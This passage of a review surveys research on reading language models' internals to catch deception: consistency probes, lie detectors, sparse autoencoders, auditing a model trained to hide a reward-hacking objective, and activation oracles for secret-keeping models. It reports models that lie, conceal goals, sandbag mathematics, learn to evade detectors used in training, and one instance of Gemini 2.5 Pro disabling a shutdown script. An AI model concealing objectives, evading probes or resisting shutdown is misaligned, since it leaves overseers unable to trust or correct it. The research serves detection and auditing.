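Suppose the probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "Are cats mammals? No" a probability of 0.2. The loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both probabilities were 0.5, the loss would be 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. To answer the question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85, or "yes".

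The loss would also be 0.05 if the two probabilities were swapped, so training does not determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings and reported the more accurate one, which requires some knowledge of the answers. They also describe a way to choose between the readings that, in principle, needs no labels.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS with six models on ten sets of questions, on topics such as film reviews, news and common sense. Without the one model that had been trained on most of these datasets, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one option, were right 67.2 per cent of the time. A probe trained with the right labels reached 83.7 per cent, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS did not extract.

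In another test, the researchers began the prompt with wrongly answered questions to encourage the models to keep answering wrongly. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This is only one model, but it is the kind of result a judge would want, because CCS could still extract the information when the model's answers got worse.

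### Other features that fit the rule

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can satisfy the rule perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, instead of knowledge. The probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when a question mentions an animal, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to one and the probe is always confident, so its loss is zero, the lowest possible. Yet it would wrongly answer "yes" to "Are cats reptiles?" because the question mentions an animal.

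The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. Whether it does depends on which features are most prominent in the activations, so the researchers made some irrelevant ones prominent. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS probes trained on the language model Chinchilla then did no better than chance at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and many of them identified the added word perfectly.

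In a more realistic version, the prompt included a fictional expert's opinion of the review, and the probes predicted that opinion instead. In a third version, the examples showed a character who disliked capitalism and gave wrong answers whenever a text was about a company. She had not yet answered the final question, but nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer she could be expected to give.

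These results point to a deeper problem, which is that a probe could be tracking the beliefs of whichever speaker the model is simulating. To predict text from the internet, a model benefits from representing what many kinds of people believe, including political groups, followers of superstitions and famous individuals. Each set of beliefs is roughly consistent, so it satisfies the rule about negation and would probably satisfy other rules of logic too. The experiment with the expert does not prove that the probe tracked a speaker's beliefs, because, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, it may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.

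Burns had argued that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar's team expected far too many to list. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the weakness to an assumption in CCS. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, and CCS relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge. The paper proposes a different normalisation.

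Farquhar and colleagues also cite Emmons, who observed that a standard statistical method that ignores the rule about negation was about 97 per cent as effective as CCS on the same pairs of texts. This suggests much of the benefit came from comparing "Yes" with "No". Recent lie detectors still use such comparisons.

### From truth to lies

Most later work returned to labelled examples and trained probes to detect lies. Researchers usually got their examples by instructing a model to be honest or dishonest, which made it hard to tell whether a probe had learned to recognise lying or just the instruction.

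Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with many pairs of instructions and tested them on ten sets of honest and deceptive answers. A probe trained with the standard instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797. Yet probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A near-perfect score on familiar examples is therefore weak evidence that a probe will work on unfamiliar ones. Natarajan and colleagues advise developers to decide which kind of deception worries them and pick a probe to match, but a judge may not know in advance what kind to expect.

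von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, investigated what probes pick up instead of truth. They had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and an astronomer who thinks that the Sun circles the Earth. They also collected the same models' true answers as ordinary assistants, for a total of 8,916 answers. Most earlier probes separated the two kinds well, but they could have done so by recognising the instruction to play a character.

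Several probes failed when the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same instruction. On Llama 3.3 70B, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328, so it usually rated the false answer as more honest.

Another test asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The researchers compared the right answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square brackets, and nearly every earlier probe scored the wrong answer higher. The probes had learned to detect obedience, which usually accompanied honesty in their training examples.

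The researchers then trained a new probe, adding examples in which the instructions demanded a wrong answer. It scored 0.976 on the role-playing test with identical instructions and never fell below 0.9 on the other two models. Better training data alone produced this large improvement. But other misleading cues probably remain, because one earlier probe passed the tests for obedience and similar cues on Gemma 4 but scored only 0.171 on the role-playing answers.

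Other results on unfamiliar material are just as uneven. *Rift* (2026) found that a probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.000. Its evidence that one probe works across model families was less clear once the researchers controlled for prompt length. According to *PAIR* (2026), simple correctness probes, which researchers had mostly tested on single exchanges, fail when earlier turns of a conversation contain misleading material.

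It is also unclear whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested this on seven models by pushing their activations along directions that detected invented facts. It reports that directions good for detecting these inventions consistently did not correct them. A probe can therefore be a useful warning sign but poor evidence of what caused the answer.

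### Obtaining certain examples of deception

Testing a lie detector requires examples that are known to be lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have enough such examples. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users with a certain name could be following a reflex rather than trying to deceive them.

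Role-play causes similar confusion. In one common test, the model plays a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but surrounded its reply with descriptions of the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they struggled to get it to say anything else, so its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere.

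Researchers can avoid the question of motive by looking for any statement that the model believes to be false, but they still need evidence of the belief. To get it, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hide something and deny it, and kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the secret.

They also looked for signs of the secret in unrelated tasks. One model had learned that the user was a woman. When the researchers asked it to translate the user's account of a trip to the bakery into French, it used the feminine forms *allée* and *contente*. When they asked it directly about the user's gender, it denied having any information.

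The two probes in the study did much worse on these lies than on lies that models were instructed to tell. One probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, and the other's fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers identified correctly, so guessing would give 0.5. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had used the same reasoning to select the examples.

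Cooney and colleagues also corrected a well-known 2025 result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that their probe caught at least 96 per cent of lies while flagging 1 per cent of ordinary answers, but the code for setting the threshold contained an error. With the error fixed, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of lies.

All such tests require another way to detect the lie, because researchers must show that the model believes the opposite of what it said. They can therefore test probes only on lies they can detect by other means, and the lies that matter most may not be among them.

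### Identical denials

In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported much better results on most of the same kind of lies in *Telling FIBS*. They trained larger probes, which read several layers and many words at once, on 163,016 transcripts. In nearly all of these, anyone could identify the lie by comparing the answer with earlier parts of the conversation or with well-known facts. To test an answer, they added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", filled in first "Yes" and then "No" as the model's reply, and took the difference between the probe's two scores.

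They then applied the probes to lies that a reader could not identify from the transcript. For example, two models may deny the same hidden goal in the same words when only one of them has it. They tested eight models with hidden behaviour, seven of them from Cooney's team. The AUROC was 0.904 to 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with secrets about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one trained to do badly at mathematics. They present evidence that, when asked, this last model often did not believe it had this goal.

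Probes also did well on politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. All four types of probe scored at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. This test left out answers that were only partly false, so it was easier than a judge's usual task.

A much simpler method worked about as well on the hidden goals. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to admitting the lie and to denying it. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this measure and 0.908 for their most complex probe. A model that denies lying may still give "No, I did not respond truthfully" a higher probability than it would after an honest answer, so a judge might sometimes get the same information without a probe.

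The eighth model shows that simulated speakers are still a problem. It recommended a fictional cloud company to business customers and denied doing so, but behaved like the original model with free users. The probe caught 94 per cent of the denials to business customers at a false alarm rate of 2 per cent. When a free user asked about the same goal, the probe caught only 2 per cent of the denials, so someone auditing the model through a free account would have found nothing. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free users may "believe" it has no hidden goal.

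In a debate, a model assigned the false side may be simulating an advocate who believes that side, and a probe might then track the advocate's beliefs rather than the model's own.

### What a flag is worth to a judge

Suppose a judge has 1,000 claims to check, of which 20 are lies. The detector catches 90 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of true claims. It flags 18 lies and 49 of the 980 true claims, 67 in total. Only about 27 per cent of the flagged claims are lies, so a judge who rejected all of them would mostly be rejecting true claims.

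The flags still help the judge decide where to look. The judge can examine the 67 flagged claims instead of all 1,000 and find 18 of the 20 lies. In the contract debate, Bob could concentrate on Alice's flagged statements and ask her for a quote to support each one.

A stricter threshold makes each flag more reliable. If a detector caught 73 per cent of lies with 1 per cent false alarms, as in Cooney's correction, it would flag about 15 lies and 10 true claims. About 60 per cent of its flags would be right, but it would miss five lies instead of two.

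The value of a flag also depends on how common lies are. Suppose the rules assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, and both know which is which. Half of their main claims are then lies, and a flag from the original detector would be right about 95 per cent of the time. When nobody assigns sides, the judge has to estimate how often the model lies, which is hard when the model may be hiding its lies.

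Even a perfect lie detector would not flag an honest mistake. If Alice wrongly believes that clause 412 is harmless, her statement will pass. The detector also scores only the claims it is given, so it cannot alert the judge to a clause that neither the debaters nor the judge raises.

### Helping labellers with a lie detector

The people who label answers for training are also judges. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied what happens to a model when its labellers use a lie detector. They created a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, and one truthful and one deceptive reply. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable material to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened lately.

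The researchers trained a linear probe on 5 per cent of the examples, for which they assumed that expensive and reliable labels were available. They simulated cheaper labellers for the rest. A truthful reply was worth 1 to these labellers, an unflagged lie 2 and a flagged lie −1. If Rₜ is the value of the truthful reply and R_d that of the deceptive one, the labeller prefers the truth with probability

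exp(Rₜ) / (exp(Rₜ) + exp(R_d)).

An unflagged lie therefore wins about 73 per cent of the time. The same formula gives about 12 per cent for a flagged lie, although the paper gives 5 per cent. The researchers then trained versions of Llama with up to 8 billion parameters on these preferences.

This arrangement still rewards any lie that gets past the detector, but the trained models often became honest. A model that learned from a fixed set of paired replies was deceptive less than 25 per cent of the time at realistic detector settings. A model that learned by trying out its own replies became honest if the detector caught enough lies, or if training kept the model close enough to an honest starting point. In one such run, with a detector that caught 95 per cent of lies, 8 per cent of the model's replies were deceptive.

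Training against a detector can also teach a model to evade it. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend training with a detector that catches more than 90 per cent of lies on the relevant material, then checking the finished model with a second detector that was not used in training. That catch rate is hard to reach. Their own detector reached it with about 1 per cent false alarms, but on examples very similar to its training data. The results also come from one dataset with simulated labellers, and the models had already been trained to be honest.

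### Probes as a reward for accuracy

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to provide the reward itself. They wanted to reduce invented facts, which a model may state without intending to deceive. They had Gemma 3 12B write long answers on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, picked out the factual claims and marked those that were wrong or unsupported. The researchers used these labels to train two probes on Gemma's activations, one to find claims and another to estimate whether each claim was invented.

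When the estimate was high, Gemma had to keep, withdraw or correct the claim. Two other probes scored the withdrawals and corrections, and Gemma was trained to raise those scores, along with ratings of how readable and relevant its text was. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so changes in the trained model's own activations could not affect its reward. Prasad and colleagues found that this safeguard worked in their experiment, but they say it might stop working with longer training.

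The complete system produced 58 per cent fewer invented facts than the original model. Ten points of this came from the trained model inventing less before any corrections, and 13 from fixing or withdrawing claims. The other 35 came from inserting corrections while Gemma was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more accurate. For each correction, the system generated 32 candidates and used the best. When Gemma wrote without inserted corrections, its answers contained about 63 claims both before and after training, so it did not reduce invented facts by making fewer claims.

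Using the probes to compute rewards for the main part of the training cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search. But the probes caught only 56 per cent of the trained model's invented facts, and the model mishandled 42 per cent of those they caught.

The researchers asked Gemma to rate its own corrections from 1 to 10, then used either these ratings or the probes to choose among 256 attempts. Choosing with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. The activations therefore contained information about which corrections were good that was missing from Gemma's ratings, and a readout might give a judge that information.

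*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) also uses a model's internal signals as a reward during training. In Prasad's experiment, Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final results, although the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. The probes learned to predict what Gemini would conclude after a web search. It is unknown whether they would still be accurate on questions that Gemini could not settle, which are the ones where a judge would most need them.

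## Sparse autoencoders and the search for a hidden objective

A probe detects one property that somebody has to choose in advance, and a judge may not know which property to choose. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require that choice, or any labels. It is a network that learns a large dictionary of features, which are directions in activation space that each stand for a concept. It then rewrites every activation as a sum of a few of these features. In the contract debate, the judge could read which features are active while Alice defends clause 412, and might notice something neither debater had raised.

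### Turning an activation into a list

Early attempts to interpret networks one neuron at a time were discouraging. A neuron is a unit that computes a single number, and in one image network, the same neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept as a direction spread over many neurons. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions, so concepts can share neurons with only slight interference. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate the concepts that share neurons.

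Let h be an activation. The autoencoder computes a strength for each feature i, then uses the strengths to rebuild the activation:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · h + bᵢ) and ĥ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

The weights wᵢ and the constant bᵢ determine when the feature becomes active, dᵢ is its direction in the dictionary, with a length of 1, and c is another constant. Training minimises the average of

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

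The first part is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is an L1 sparsity penalty (Munigety, 2026, *From Correlation to Cause*), which is the sum of the active features' strengths multiplied by λ.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (2, 2), and λ is 0.1. The dictionary could rebuild it from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a strength of 2, for a penalty of 0.4. It could also use the single diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) with a strength of 2.83, for a penalty of 0.28. The second penalty is smaller, so if this combination comes up often, training will tend to give it its own feature. The formula doesn't take meaning into account. Researchers hope that the combinations common enough to get their own features are concepts, but they have to check this afterwards.

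A new feature is identified only by a number. To label it, researchers run a large collection of texts through the model and find the passages where the feature is strongest. A person or a language model then reads those passages and writes a short description of what they have in common. A user of the finished tool can click on a word to see the labels of its active features, strongest first. The user can also open a feature to see its passages, with the words that activate it highlighted. For clause 412, the judge might see "warranty terms", "exceptions" and "traps and tricks", and the last would be a good reason to question Alice further.

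Such a label describes when a feature is active, which may differ from what the feature does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example involving neurons, which researchers label in much the same way. One neuron pushes a Llama model towards the word "John" when a prompt is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels or about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. But the automated description of what activates the neuron does not include the name.

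Even an accurate label does not show that the model uses the feature. Munigety tested this on GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The autoencoder found features that responded very selectively to particular names. Switching one off lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.7 logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities), compared with an average preference of 3.73. But with fifteen such features off at once, the model still got 98 per cent of the prompts right. The most selective features also tended to affect the answer least. This was a small experiment on a weak model, but it is a reason not to trust a feature just because its label looks precise.

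### A model with a known secret

To test whether features can expose a model's hidden objective, researchers need a model whose hidden objective they already know. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic made one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Its objective concerns reward models, networks that score answers during training in place of human raters. Exploiting a reward model's systematic errors is a form of reward hacking.

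*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Marks's team trained the model. The team first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The study supposedly found 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

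The other five biases were held out of training to test whether the model had learned to please reward models in general or had only picked up 47 habits, which would give it no reason to act on the other five. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and found that training made it exploit the held-out biases more as well. One of the invented biases also gave the model a motive for secrecy, because reward models supposedly gave extremely low scores to any answer admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour.

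The replica shows how a model can stop stating something it could state before. In one conversation, a user asked why it had given the efficiency of photosynthesis in two formats, as "3.5% (or roughly 1:28 odds)". Before the last stage of training, the model answered that reward models were biased towards this and cited the Oxford study. After that stage, it called the odds format "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful".

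Four teams of researchers investigated the original model without knowing its objective. They had to discover the goal behind its odd habits, not just notice the chocolate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success in earlier audits of this model "crucially relied on training data access". Access helped because the data contained the invented documents, which describe the biases outright.

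Sheshadri and colleagues point out that Marks's team had trained the autoencoder on the same invented documents, so it was not an independent source of evidence either. An auditor who followed a suspicious feature to the passages that activated it could find themselves reading about the Oxford study, just as if they had searched the data directly.

Auditors could learn something about the hidden objective without access to the model's activations. The model had learned not to reveal its objective when speaking as an assistant, but auditors could ask it to write the user's side of the conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues report that this revealed something about the biases in 1.2 per cent of attempts on the original model, while asking it to complete a third-person account of why "the assistant" behaved strangely worked in 11.4 per cent. Neither method worked on their replica after the last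 stage of training, which taught it to conceal its objective. An auditor could therefore get a strong hint from the original by repeating the second prompt a few dozen times, and any interpretability tool has to be compared with simple methods like this.

### AI agents as auditors

An auditing game with human teams is hard to repeat because a team can't play again once it knows the answer. Teams also differ in skill, so results from four teams can't establish how much the features contributed. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), by Bricken and colleagues, addressed this by using AI agents as the auditors. Researchers can start many agents from the same point, give only some of them a tool, and compare how often each group wins. This tests the tool's usability, with an AI agent in the position of the judge.

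The agents could talk to the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. In one investigation, an agent used the tools and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. A single agent discovered the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts under realistic conditions. Agents tended to fix on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. They found that interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning, were both key to the agents' success.

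These results may not carry over to people. The agents sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways a human auditor would not. Bricken and colleagues also used this game while developing the agents, so the agents may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

Whether the features helped depended on the autoencoder's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Bricken's agents could win with an autoencoder trained on the model's own data, but failed with one whose training texts did not include the invented documents. They see two possible reasons for concern. The first autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching the training data for incriminating passages. Autoencoders may also learn features only for concepts that appear often and directly in their training texts, and so miss a conclusion that the model had pieced together from many documents,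 none of which stated it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit in 2026, mainly to test readouts in whole sentences, and included an autoencoder trained only on general text. The autoencoder did not reliably help the agents, even when they also had the full training data. It had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that reward models have biases. This gap in coverage is serious for a judge because the missing idea explained the individual biases.

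Sheshadri and colleagues got a more hopeful result with an off-the-shelf autoencoder that had not been trained on the invented documents or on activations from their modified Llama. To narrow down the features, they summed each feature's activation at the marker that opens the model's reply, across all the prompts in one of their training sets, and examined the 20 with the highest totals.

One of these, Feature 30277, was active when the model put a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places, recommended a film or encouraged people to vote. A person reading the highlighted words in those conversations would see that a single feature connected these seemingly unrelated habits. In the invented documents, the feature also responded to mentions of the Oxford study. But in ordinary conversations with the original Llama, it was active mainly on chemistry, technology and machine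 learning. A label based on those conversations would probably have been something like "technical content", which would not have raised concern.

The researchers already knew the objective when they picked out this feature, and they say they are unsure whether finding it would have helped an auditing team. The result shows that a general autoencoder can contain a useful clue, but not that someone who didn't know the objective would recognise it. Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, so that researchers can compare tools on more than one such behaviour.

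### Reading an activation as single words

Anthropic introduced a related tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, its July 2026 paper on the representations that Claude can report on and reason with. The lens lists the vocabulary words that an activation is "poised to be verbalized as", a phrase from *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of such lenses. It avoids both the learned dictionary and the labelling that sparse autoencoders require.

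It works by estimating how a change in a middle layer would affect the end of the network. If raising one number in the middle layer by 0.1 raises a number near the end by 0.05, the ratio is 0.5. The Jacobian is the table of these ratios for every pair of numbers. It varies with the text, so researchers average it over a large number of positions in different texts. For an activation h at layer ℓ, the lens then computes

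word scores = W · norm(J h),

where J is the averaged Jacobian for that layer, norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output, and W is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final activation into a score for each word. The readout is the words with the highest scores.

While Alice writes that clause 412 is harmless, the judge might see "void" and "trap" near the top of this list. No third party has to interpret the labels, because they come from the model's own vocabulary. But a few words cannot express who voids what, or under which condition, and a concept that has no single word may not show up clearly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make the same criticism of autoencoders and an earlier lens, since each can only describe an activation as a weighted list of items from a fixed vocabulary.

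The average is also quite noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy ratios. Their J++ lens sorts activations into groups, fits a separate Jacobian to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present this as an early result.

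*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, accepts the main findings and expects the lens to be useful but limited in practice. For example, it suggests that auditors could use the lens to form hypotheses about why a model behaved strangely, then test them by other means. A judge could similarly treat "trap" as a reason to question Alice rather than as proof that she is lying.

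### Useful tools or complete understanding

Both tools can reveal part of what a model represents. Olah had earlier hoped for much more, to turn a network into something like readable source code. A judge would need an account nearly that complete to be shown that Alice does not see a trap in the contract.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on this as its main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) announced that the team would instead choose problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and measure progress on concrete tasks, partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, mostly trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. Looking back, it could not say what a somewhat smaller reconstruction error meant for how well it understood a model.

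Nanda and colleagues learned more from testing autoencoders on tasks. A probe built from a few readable features mostly did not handle unfamiliar material better than an ordinary probe, though they had expected it to. Autoencoders also worked poorly for removing knowledge from a model, but they revealed things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that represent whether the model knows facts about a person or thing. The researchers concluded that autoencoders are good for open-ended discovery, and that someone who already knows what to look for does better to build a dataset for it. For a judge, this suggests using features to form a suspicion and a probe or a direct question to test it.

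The team prefers simple methods even when the problem seems to call for complicated ones. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it, and did not need to look at its activations. When the team made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

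Critics fear that researchers will pursue task scores instead of understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods need more resources than methods that only use a model's outputs, yet have to beat them on the same tasks. Work will then survive because it performs better, whether or not it explains anything. In the discussion of DeepMind's post, another critic asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical effects of their theories before inventing them. Nanda and colleagues accept that some of the field should pursue basic science and say they cannot rule out that the ambitious programme would succeed with more time. But they claim that most researchers already lean too far towards this kind of work.

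Anthropic, where much of the ambitious work took place, has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026 that over the past year the team had shifted from fully decomposing networks to research likely to help safety work within about 18 months. It now focuses on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. The method that worked on Gemini's shutdown problem may therefore become less useful as the need for it grows.

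### The case that networks are already readable

Some researchers think the ambitious programme failed because it started from a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of that evidence while at OpenAI. If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly, without first training an autoencoder to untangle them.

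Cammarata went back to InceptionV1, the image network with the neuron for cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks that this neuron detects a V shape common to both. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had been easy to interpret, which Cammarata blames on architectural problems and weak tools. He retrained the network with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Smaller versions used broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated ones.

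Cammarata reports similar findings for language models. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and he examines each side separately. In Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of these sides have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Many sides that seem to mix several jobs turn out to have one job that broadened. For example, a neuron that detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. He stresses that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how much attention a researcher pays to weak activity.

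In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published a technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They tested whether a neuron's description predicts when it will be active, and how many neurons a model needs at once. In one model, keeping only the 320 strongest of 4,096 neurons at each word made predictions 2.9 per cent worse.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, applied the second test to 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed for each word rose about twentyfold because the largest model has many more neurons. So even if every neuron had a perfect label, a judge would have to read more labels as models became more capable.

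Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, partly support Cammarata. They used the Jacobian lens to read what each neuron adds to a model's output, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. The "John" neuron can be used for both a hacking tool and a Gospel because it adds the same thing to the output in both cases. Recalling a fact usually involved many neurons, but most of them represented something related to the fact.

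Both sides may be right about different parts of a network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to share space in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, but not in the MLP neurons, which do much of the computing between reading and adding. Fraser-Taliente's autoencoder was applied to the residual stream. Readable neurons would not by themselves make that stream readable, but auditors could examine them as well.

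Knowing what the parts represent is also not nearly enough to know how they work together. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even with a perfect set of features, the connections between them would still have to share the residual stream. As a result, two features that never interact in practice can appear strongly connected. A judge who traced such a connection from "warranty" to "deceive the client" could accuse Alice of a plan that her network never carries out.

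This helps to explain how experts can disagree so widely about how much is understood. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. His estimate could be right even if most neurons have one main function, just as someone could know every word in a contract without knowing what it commits them to. The neurons that remain obscure could also hold the knowledge a judge needs, and even 2 per cent of a network with a million neurons is 20,000 neurons.

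## Activation oracles: asking questions about a model's internal state

With a list of active features, the judge has to work out which one matters. In a debate, the judge usually knows what to look for, because the debaters have disagreed about something specific. If Alice writes that clause 412 is harmless and Bob calls it a trap, the judge would like to ask what Alice's activations contain about the clause's effect and get the answer in a sentence rather than a score or a list of words.

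An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea from LatentQA, a method Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced a year earlier.

### How an oracle reads an activation

LatentQA relies on questions whose answers the researchers already know. They instruct an assistant to talk like a pirate, for example, and record its activations during a conversation. They then train a second model to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from the activations alone. Earlier models of this kind were trained for narrow tasks, such as describing what a model believed about its user. Karvonen and colleagues wanted one they could ask any question.

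Their oracle is a copy of the target model with some extra trained weights. Its prompt contains a row of question marks, one for each recorded activation, followed by the question in plain language. The question marks are only placeholders. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the recorded activation v to the activation h that the oracle has computed for the placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

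The double bars stand for length, so the formula rescales v to the length of h, keeping its direction, and adds the result to h. If h were (3, 4), with a length of 5, and v were (0, 10), the oracle would continue with (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). LatentQA had replaced h completely. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement at the same layer, activations at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training, so they switched to addition.

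The researchers trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. About 64,000 were LatentQA's questions about hidden instructions. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was favourable or a statement was true. In the remaining 600,000, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the position the activation came from. These examples need no human labels, so researchers can make as many as they like from ordinary text. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, took about ten hours on one graphics processor.

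### Models trained to keep a secret

All the training activations came from ordinary models. To see whether oracles would still work far from this material, Karvonen and colleagues tried them on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets:

- **A secret word.** Twenty models each gave hints about a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word in 21 per cent of tests, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method.
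- **A hidden instruction.** A model received an extra instruction in code and followed it without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59 per cent of tests, compared with 52 per cent.
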